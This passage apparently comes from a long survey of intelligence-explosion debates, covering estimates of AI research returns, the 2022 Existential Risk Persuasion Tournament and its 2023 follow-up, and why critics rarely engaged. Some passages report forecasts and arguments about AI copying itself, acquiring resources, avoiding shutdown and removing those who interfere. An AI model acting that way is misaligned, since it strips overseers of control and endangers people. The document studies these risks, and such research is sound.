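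By the same measure, research effort on semiconductors rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, while chips doubled about 21 times. If cumulative effort grew at the same rate as research effort, *r* for hardware is about 5. Research productivity fell steeply, as Thorstad says, but far too slowly to have prevented an explosion if better chips had been able to do the research themselves. Chips couldn't do research, and even if they could, physical steps such as building factories would have limited them. Still, falling research productivity by itself is not evidence that *r* is below 1.

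### Estimates of *r*

The case for a high *r* in AI starts with how fast software has improved. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of how long efficiency takes to double.

| Field | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Image recognition (training) | 16 months |
| Language translation (training) | 4 to 6 months |
| Go (training) | 4 months |
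| Language models (training) | 8 months; 95% interval 5 to 14 |
| Language models (cost of running) | 3.6 months, partly from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins |
| Algorithms of all kinds, on large problems | About a quarter under a year; about a quarter 1 to 3 years; almost half with practically no improvement |

Forethought settles on about six months for language models. Using the number of human researchers as a rough measure of research effort, it concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which would put *r* above 1. The last row gives Thorstad some support, since it suggests that many algorithms are close to the best possible. But that row covers all of computer science, and language models have been improving much faster than algorithms in general.

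An uncertain doubling time makes *r* uncertain too. If research effort doubles every ten months and efficiency doubles every eight, *r* is 10/8, or 1.25. At the ends of the interval in the table, *r* would be 2 or about 0.7, so the same estimate is consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

The choice of statistical method also matters. *Rebooting the Singularity* uses figures from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which compares ways of measuring how research effort turns into new ideas. For linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, a draft of the reply gave an *r* of 1.51. The draft was supposed to use the results of the simplest method, which was thought to introduce fewer errors from the choice of model. The median from a more elaborate model was 1.08. In another field the two methods gave much closer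 values, 1.66 and 1.58. After correction, one of the draft's 90% intervals ran from 0.82 to 2.42. At the low end, each doubling would take 16% longer than the last, and at the high end it would take a third less time.

The forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates put a lot of probability above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1. According to the post, the measures of both research effort and its results are very imperfect. On present evidence, *r* is probably above 1 for some kinds of AI software, but nobody can be very confident that it is above 1 for the kind that would do the research.

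Applying these estimates to AI researchers requires another assumption. *Rebooting the Singularity* assumes by default that twice the effective computing power provides twice the research effort. One reason to accept this is that a company that keeps hiring people has to choose from less talented candidates, while copies of its best AI researcher would all be equally good. But the copies would also share the same blind spots. If doubling their number helped only as much as hiring 50% more people, then at *r* = 1.25 each doubling would take 1.16 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times.

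The value of *r* may also change over time. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model the distance to the limits of software efficiency as a separate quantity. They also account for the initial speed-up from automation and for losses when many researchers work in parallel. This is closer to what Thorstad asked for, since a value of *r* above 1 today does not guarantee growth through many orders of magnitude.

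### What computing power limits

AI researchers can think of new ideas quickly, but they still need computers to test them. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new generation of AI can take months. Forethought argues that better algorithms would reduce both problems because experiments and training runs would need less computation. Epoch AI points out that if the number of chips also kept growing, research effort would rise faster than it would from efficiency gains alone.

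This only partly answers Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments, efficiency gains will let them run many more, but if the important lessons appear only in the largest models, each experiment may keep using most of the available computing power. Each time efficiency improves, developers can also train an equally good model in less time or a better one in the same time, but they can't use the whole gain for both.

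The choice matters because of the time it takes one AI to produce the next, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below one month, for example, there can be only twelve generations in a year. Each might be a huge improvement, but capability cannot become infinite by a finite date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. A mathematical singularity is therefore harder to get than the *r* model implies. The paper also gives an example of growth that is faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Thorstad's arguments against hyperbolic growth do not automatically exclude growth of that kind.

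The same paper points out that these models describe an explosion in efficiency, not in intelligence. A thousandfold gain in efficiency gives a company a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same quality, but it does not show that any of them would exceed human intelligence by as much as humans exceed mice. The models may understate what would happen, because AI could also use its research to make itself more intelligent. But they leave Thorstad's fifth reason largely unanswered.

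### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure of performance that shows a consistent exponential increase. METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete now fits that description, with doubling times of several months. This is good evidence against the claim that progress is at best linear on almost any measure. But this trend, like rising benchmark scores and revenue, is only weak evidence about *r*, because companies were also using much more computing power and employing more researchers over the same period.

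AI's recent results in mathematics bear on the fishing argument. In a short time, AI solved several problems that had looked very hard, some of which experts had worked on for decades. Thorstad is still right that difficulty depends on the problem, but how quickly a researcher runs out of solvable problems evidently depends on the researcher as well. The results do not show how long AI can keep making such discoveries, or whether research on AI itself would go the same way.

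Direct evidence would come from AI doing AI research, which *From AGI to ASI* described in June 2026 as having only just begun. Estimates of how much AI speeds up this research still range from almost nothing to fourfold. As long as people do an essential part of the work, they limit its pace, so a modest speed-up now is weak evidence about what would happen without them. *From AGI to ASI* recommends tracking how much AI research is automated and how much AI improves itself. This tracking would take little effort compared with the value of an early warning.

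Even with good tracking, researchers might have to wait a while for an answer. Suppose that AI does all the research at a company, computing power stays fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With *r* at 1.25, the next two doublings take 5.2 and 4.5 months. With *r* at 0.8, they take 7.1 and 8.5 months. All four fall within or just outside the existing estimate of 5 to 14 months for language models, so researchers would need more precise measurements, or several more doublings, to tell the two cases apart.

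## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Written debates about the future of AI, such as the one between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have rarely brought the two sides closer to agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more controlled debate, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with stated probabilities, prize money and four months of discussion. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group changed the other's views much. The two groups have since been about equally accurate on short-range questions, so their records don't show whose long-range view deserves more trust. In a smaller study in 2023, people on each side could explain the other side's arguments well but still disagreed.

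### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. According to the full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the rest studied biological, nuclear or climate risks, or long-run risks in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and members debated again before revising their individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

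The organizers could reward accuracy on questions about the next few years, but the answers to questions about 2100 would come too late. Philip Tetlock, one of the organizers, had helped develop a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which he and his coauthors recommended in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). It rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If those forecasters are trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their answers may be to work out the truth. But the method can also reward people for knowing the conventional opinion, even if it is wrong.

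Participants could also win prizes for persuasion, which meant writing reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Scott Alexander explained in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the organizers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce good shared predictions.

### Four months without agreement

The experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For a wider category of AI catastrophes that includes extinction, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI.

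Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future, it is puzzling that the groups did not converge. They think participants were instead looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

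The organizers could check the overestimate, so it counts as a mistake. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias. Someone who expects danger only from AI far beyond today's would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The skeptics' forecasts for 2100 also had no early test, so the same explanation could apply to them.

Some participants blamed the quality of the discussion. Damien Laird noticed fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the report describes some of the experts as well-published AI researchers. He also admitted that he was unprepared to defend his own view because he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype. Others said that they were already tired by the time the two groups met, that they weren't required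 to post after that, and that comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects.

The choice of participants may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major threat. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual in other ways.

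The format in which people are asked for a probability can also change their answers. In an accompanying survey of the public, people asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people asked for percentages. Practiced forecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, but the result is a reason not to treat 3% or 0.38% as a precise measurement of what anyone believes.

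### What the short-range questions showed

By mid-2025, the institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
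| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. These scores look similar, although the experts thought the result almost four times as likely. The logarithmic score separates the two groups more clearly, with a penalty of 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the first AI gold medal in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030.

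Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

In all these examples, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, which helps explain why neither group was more accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the third percentile of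 the tournament.

However, individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no expertise, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but was not enough to beat the trend rule.

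### Whom to trust about 2100

The institute then checked whether the participants with the best short-range scores were more or less worried about long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about each risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The superforecasters did not have a better record than the experts in this tournament, so their record here is no reason to believe their 0.38% over the experts' 3%. The experts were less surprised by AI, which is some reason to prefer their views on how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that they are right about whether powerful AI will kill everyone.

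The result does not prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions. A modest correlation would have been hard to detect, because nearly all the participants were skilled or knowledgeable and 38 questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill.

The simple rules that beat individual forecasters can't help either. Both put the chance of extinction at zero, because humans have never gone extinct.

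Waiting for the outcome would do little to show which forecast was better. The forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives to 2100, and in that case a 3% forecast of extinction gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and a 0.38% forecast gets about 0.00001. The difference is smaller than what a forecaster gains by saying 50.1% instead of 50% about one event that happens.

Someone with no view of their own could reasonably combine the two groups' forecasts, since combining forecasts worked well on the short-range questions. A simple average of the medians gives 1.7%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.1%. But combining works best when people make different mistakes that cancel out, and the members of each group may share a mistake, so the average could be far from the truth. For many decisions, the exact number may matter less than whether the risk is well above zero, as both groups' medians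 are.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to test whether better discussion would produce agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mainly safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested many of the concerned participants.

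Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Participants read background material, wrote out their reasons, and held regular video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's view.

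The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but not mainly because of the skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Lack of understanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. This is good evidence against the complaint that the tournament's participants would have agreed if they had listened more carefully. But the study chose people who strongly disagreed, and the skeptics had already taken part in the earlier tournament without changing their minds, so less committed people might have changed their views more.

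Most of the work went into finding cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The participants and organizers collected about 250 ideas and turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts. They studied a few of the most promising for about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the answer was yes.

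Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative a question was by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer should remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is zero at 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. If a person gives a "yes" the probability *c*, and would then move to *p*₁ after a "yes" or *p*₀ after a "no", the value of the question is

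H(*p*) − *c* H(*p*₁) − (1 − *c*) H(*p*₀).

Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty, which is about as much as the concerned group's best questions removed. With each person's own best question, the median reduction was about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the skeptics.

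### How much of the gap one answer would close

The question that brought the most pairs of opponents closer was similar to Alice's. It asked whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar organization, would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

The study illustrates the question's effect with two participants, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael's estimate would rise a lot and Blake's would hardly change. A "no" would shrink it to about 19. Yael thought a "yes" had a 31.5% chance, and Blake thought it had a 15% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22% and calculated an expected gap about one point smaller than the original, a reduction of roughly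 5%.

That figure is low partly because of how it is calculated. People whose probabilities are consistent can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction, because they would already have moved. If Yael is right that the chance of a "yes" is 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. The calculated gap shrinks only because the calculation uses a combined chance that is lower than Yael's. The actual answer will widen or narrow the gap by much more than one point.

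A very low forecast also limits the chance a skeptic can give to raising it sharply later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above. The median skeptic said that a "yes" from METR would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether in 2030 the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. Participants seem to have assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted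 would have a good reason for changing their minds, and probably did not mean that they would simply copy them.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk if US economic growth averaged 4% until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI before releasing it. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 10%. AI has now solved several famous ones, but by the participants' estimates this should hardly affect their views of the risk.

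These estimates of future changes of mind are unreliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about AI killing large numbers of people in two separate incidents, their median estimate was that such incidents would raise the risk to 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their starting point. They also expected new AI policies to barely change their estimates, but increased attention from policymakers had already led some of them to lower theirs. The study did not cover the effect of several surprising events occurring together, so the cruxes could explain more in combination than any one did alone.

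### What the rest of the disagreement rested on

The two groups agreed closely about whether powerful AI would arrive. The chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields by 2100 was 90% according to the skeptics and 88% according to the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

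The skeptics thought that AI would remain unable to do important tasks, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. The concerned group answered that AI could act through people and computer networks without robots, and that it would soon speed up its own development.

The groups' forecasts were closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in average well-being. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms. Each row is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

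| Period | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result as a sign that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That is true, but some of the agreement comes from the wider list of harms. For example, the skeptics were more worried than the concerned group that human misuse of AI would greatly reduce well-being by 2100. The concerned group still put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction this century at 12%, while the skeptics put it at 0.02%.

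One reason is that they disagreed about what an advanced AI would try to do. The concerned group thought that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to gather resources and remove anyone who might interfere, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The skeptics accepted that this was possible but wanted to see it happen before giving it much weight. They also thought that killing every last person would be very hard. That difficulty does not explain most of the gap, though, because the concerned group still gave a 32% chance, and the skeptics 1%, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

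One participant in the concerned group noticed that skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while people in the concerned group multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. Suppose extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance given the ones before it. The risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If survival instead requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Neither set of steps sounds unreasonable, and the results are close to the two groups' medians.

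This disagreement came from different assumptions about what normally happens. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and complicated predictions usually fail, while the concerned group started from the fate of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. The 2025 grading gives each side some support. Rules that assumed little change or a steady trend did very well overall, but forecasters who expected little from AI did badly.

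Even very fast economic growth might not settle the disagreement. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while the skeptics' median was 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI was dangerously powerful, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control AI.

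A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared two years after the discussions ended. Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI's abilities, and by spring 2026 their forecasts in the institute's later panel, LEAP, had caught up with the experts'. The skeptics in the study gave a 5% chance that by 2030 the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5%. They said that if this happened, their own median estimate would be 1%.

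## Why rigorous criticism has been scarce

The skeptics in the 2023 study of AI risk examined the other side's arguments closely. For most of the history of the singularity idea, critics seem to have given it much less attention. People who take the idea seriously and people who doubt it have both complained about this. Stigma and unclear arguments probably explain much of the shortage of criticism. The shortage was also smaller than it seemed, because believers overlooked criticism or counted only certain kinds.

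### What Chalmers and Garfinkel found

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the singularity ought to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but mostly had not interested them. Few people had appreciated I. J. Good's article when it appeared. Later discussion took place largely on internet forums, in popular books, and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. Chalmers listed a few exceptions, including symposia that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organized at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. He tentatively suggested that the idea was too speculative for most academics.

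Eight years later Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute looked at a narrower question, some writers' fear that an advanced AI would pursue a goal its makers had not intended and permanently damage civilization. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), he said that the published case for it consisted mostly of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many experts had dismissed that case, but hardly any had written down, point by point, where they thought it went wrong.

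In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel also raised objections of his own. In the classic story, an AI first becomes extremely capable, and then someone gives it a badly chosen goal. Garfinkel replied that developers usually shape goals and abilities together. For example, the rules programmers gave old chess engines made them act as if they wanted to win and also made them good at winning.

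He also criticized arguments that an AI will probably be dangerous because most possible goals are dangerous. If an airplane has ten windows that can each be open or closed, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations leave at least one open, but engineers don't choose a combination at random. This is a good objection to counting possible designs, but it doesn't show that training reliably produces safe goals. That depends on how closely training resembles careful engineering.

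Garfinkel thought there was a less than 10% chance of the kind of sudden jump in AI's abilities that the classic story requires. He had looked for a detailed defense of such a jump based on human evolution and knew of nothing longer than about a page. This was an overstatement, since Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report discusses evolution at some length, but Garfinkel was right that much of the case existed only in conversations. Some newer arguments, which he found more plausible, rested on a couple of recent blog posts. He was uncomfortable that millions of dollars and many people's careers might depend on them.

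### Stigma and silence

The best evidence for stigma comes from Holden Karnofsky, who later commissioned the study of science-fiction writers' predictions. In a blog post, GiveWell (2010), the charity evaluator he co-founded, called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks. Karnofsky himself assumed that ideas with so little expert support probably had serious flaws that the right experts could explain.

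After Holden Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he began meeting more people who worked on AI. As he recounts in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, they told him that most of their colleagues were not interested in the risks of AI, or were reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious. These colleagues did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the subject combined technical and social questions and did not bear on any problem that researchers already had to solve.

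This is secondhand evidence from one person's contacts, but it fits Chalmers's guess. It also suggests that career incentives discouraged both sides, since a computer scientist would have had as much trouble publishing a refutation of the intelligence explosion as a defense of it. Critics also risked being shunned, as Hubert Dreyfus was when AI researchers at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him.

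Experts' silence about an argument is stronger evidence that it is sound if they are likely to have examined it. Suppose that experts who examine a flawed argument publish a rebuttal 80% of the time, and that nobody publishes one against a sound argument. If there is a 90% chance that experts examined the argument, the chance of silence is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% if the argument is flawed and 100% if it is sound. Silence should then raise a reader's confidence in the argument from 50% to 78%. If there is only a 5% chance that experts examined it, the chance of silence is 96% even if the argument is flawed, and confidence should rise only to 51%.

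When believers said nobody had refuted them, they were therefore offering little evidence that they were right. Karnofsky's early assumption had the same weakness, because experts who never studied an argument would not have endorsed it either.

### Ridicule in place of argument

In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* (2010), the science journalist John Horgan called belief in the singularity a "cult" and suggested that Ray Kurzweil might be promoting it just to sell books, courses and health supplements. He also dismissed a fellow skeptic, the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who had argued that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Horgan wrote that Huebner sounded "as kooky as Kurzweil" and did not examine his data.

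Horgan did, however, answer Kurzweil's argument that, because the genome is small, the brain's design must be manageable. He said that neuroscience and genetics kept finding deeper levels of complexity, and that medicine had gained little from the human genome ten years after its first draft. This was a fair reason to doubt Kurzweil's dates for understanding the brain and defeating death. It was a weak objection to human-level AI, because slow progress against cancer and Alzheimer's disease is little evidence of whether engineers can build intelligence by another route.

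IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, which introduced the magazine's 2008 special report on the singularity, complains that the debate is "too rarely a real argument", but its own reason for doubting that people alive today will live indefinitely begins with "Because we all know it's wrong." The report itself was more serious. The editors invited neuroscientists, a roboticist, an economist, a philosopher, and researchers in nanotechnology and semiconductors, most of whom had not publicly taken a side.

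Many of these writers addressed Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which people upload their minds and escape death. Showing that uploading is far off does not refute Good's argument, which requires only a machine that can design better machines. So very little of the informed criticism of "the singularity" could have been about the intelligence explosion, even if there was plenty of it.

Defenders wanted better critics. In an online discussion of Garfinkel's talk, one participant wrote that "we have no good critics" and that prominent AI researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments too obviously wrong to spend time on. Ridicule probably worsened the shortage by leading doubters to think someone had already dealt with the idea and believers to think their opponents had nothing better to say.

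### Long arguments that keep changing

Vague arguments are also hard to criticize rigorously. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why he did not recommend donations to the institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. He wrote that he could not offer a tight refutation because the institute's arguments were too vague. He saw many possible answers to his objections and could not tell which the institute would defend.

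Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, largely agreed. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had not yet explained clearly in writing. His agreement is strong evidence for the explanation because he had a reason to deny it.

The length of the arguments was another obstacle. Someone who wanted to answer the case for a fast takeoff had to read about 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, much of it about what each man had meant. Many of the key terms, such as "optimization power" and "general intelligence", also had no agreed measure.

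The arguments also changed. Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays equally interested in a conclusion while its reasons for believing it change. He thought this could be a sign of motivated reasoning. It can also be a reasonable response to new evidence, and AI research had changed a great deal since most of the classic case was written. One test is whether people become less confident when they give up an argument. If they don't, that argument was probably not why they believed the conclusion.

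### Does close study win critics over?

Karnofsky's 2012 critique was unusually careful. One of his main objections was that the institute had ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the result to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work as a tool, that this would be much safer, and that people should expect it by default.

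Karnofsky's other main objection was that the institute's own plan looked extremely dangerous. If it designed an all-powerful AI with goals that seemed safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. His reasons were that one mistake could be fatal and that nobody could test the theory first.

Many of the institute's supporters welcomed the critique, and one commenter wrote that Karnofsky was the type of person the institute should hire. Yudkowsky replied that calling an AI a tool did not make it much easier to design safely. A system administrator said that once a program reliably gave him good answers, he usually let it act on them with as little human input as possible. Developers later did roughly the same with chatbots, turning them into agents that write code and operate computers.

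By early 2015, Karnofsky had come to see the risk as real, and he announced the change publicly in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). The reception of *Superintelligence* had surprised him most. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it attracted wide and often favorable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern. None of the critics he read used his tool argument, and he did not find their other objections convincing.

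Karnofsky's case is weaker evidence that serious critics end up persuaded than it is often taken to be, because he had believed since at least 2010 that AI carried enormous risks. In 2012 he was criticizing an organization and its plan, and he later changed his mind mainly about what the experts' silence meant. By his own account, learning more about AI and coming to think better of the people who worried about it also influenced him.

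A participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's talk offered another reason to expect conversions. There are several separate arguments that AI could be catastrophic, so anyone who studies them all will probably accept at least one. If there are five, and a given reader has an independent 20% chance of accepting each, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This would be true even if all five were wrong, so such conversions are weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

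Studying the arguments does not always make people more convinced of them. Garfinkel found the classic arguments quite convincing at first and became more doubtful as he studied them, though he still thought AI safety was worth working on. The skeptics in the 2023 study hardly changed their estimates of the risk. A few critics may have been converted, but that cannot explain why there were so few to begin with.

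### Waiting for evidence

Garfinkel also blamed weak feedback, which is as much a problem for people trying to influence the distant future as for long-range forecasters. Critics get weak feedback too, since someone who correctly argued in 2008 that takeoff would be slow might wait decades for confirmation.

But much of the missing criticism could have been written without new evidence. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an argument against fast takeoff that seems to have changed many people's minds. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s. He thought that people worried about AI had deferred to one another too much, and had often underestimated how uncertain the best-known among them were. Another participant recalled colleagues carefully interpreting brief, cryptic remarks they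 had heard thirdhand, and thought they would have done better to take an online course in machine learning.

### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

An earlier dispute, over nanotechnology, shows how these obstacles can combine even when a leading expert engages. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, devices that would build things by moving reactive molecules into place with atomic precision. He thought they could transform medicine and manufacturing, and that self-replicating ones could threaten life on Earth. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, first took an interest in nanotechnology because of the book, but later became Drexler's most prominent critic.

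In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a chemical reaction. These fingers, he said, would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler and several colleagues replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface could hold one and a single tool the other. They also pointed to the ribosome, which assembles proteins in living cells without such fingers.

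They also found that Smalley had used the wrong numbers. He had assumed that an assembler would place a billion atoms a second, whereas Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) proposed about a million. At Smalley's rate, one assembler would take about 19 million years to place the atoms in 12 grams of carbon, and at Drexler's about 19 billion. Both men knew that a useful system would need huge numbers of assemblers, so the error did not settle their dispute. But it suggested that Smalley had not studied the design he was criticizing.

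*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reprints the letters the two men exchanged in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler began by accusing Smalley of misrepresenting him. He said that he had never proposed picking up individual atoms, and that his machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbors without extra fingers to hold them.

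Smalley's finger argument therefore did not apply to Drexler's proposal, but his next question did. If the assembler worked like an enzyme, as one of Drexler's comparisons suggested, it would need water, and chemistry in water cannot make steel or silicon crystals. If it worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that, according to Smalley, had "eluded us for centuries".

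Drexler replied to Smalley by describing a miniature factory in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, with no enzymes or living cells. Controlling the molecules' positions would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or make something else. For the details, he referred Smalley to his book *Nanosystems*.

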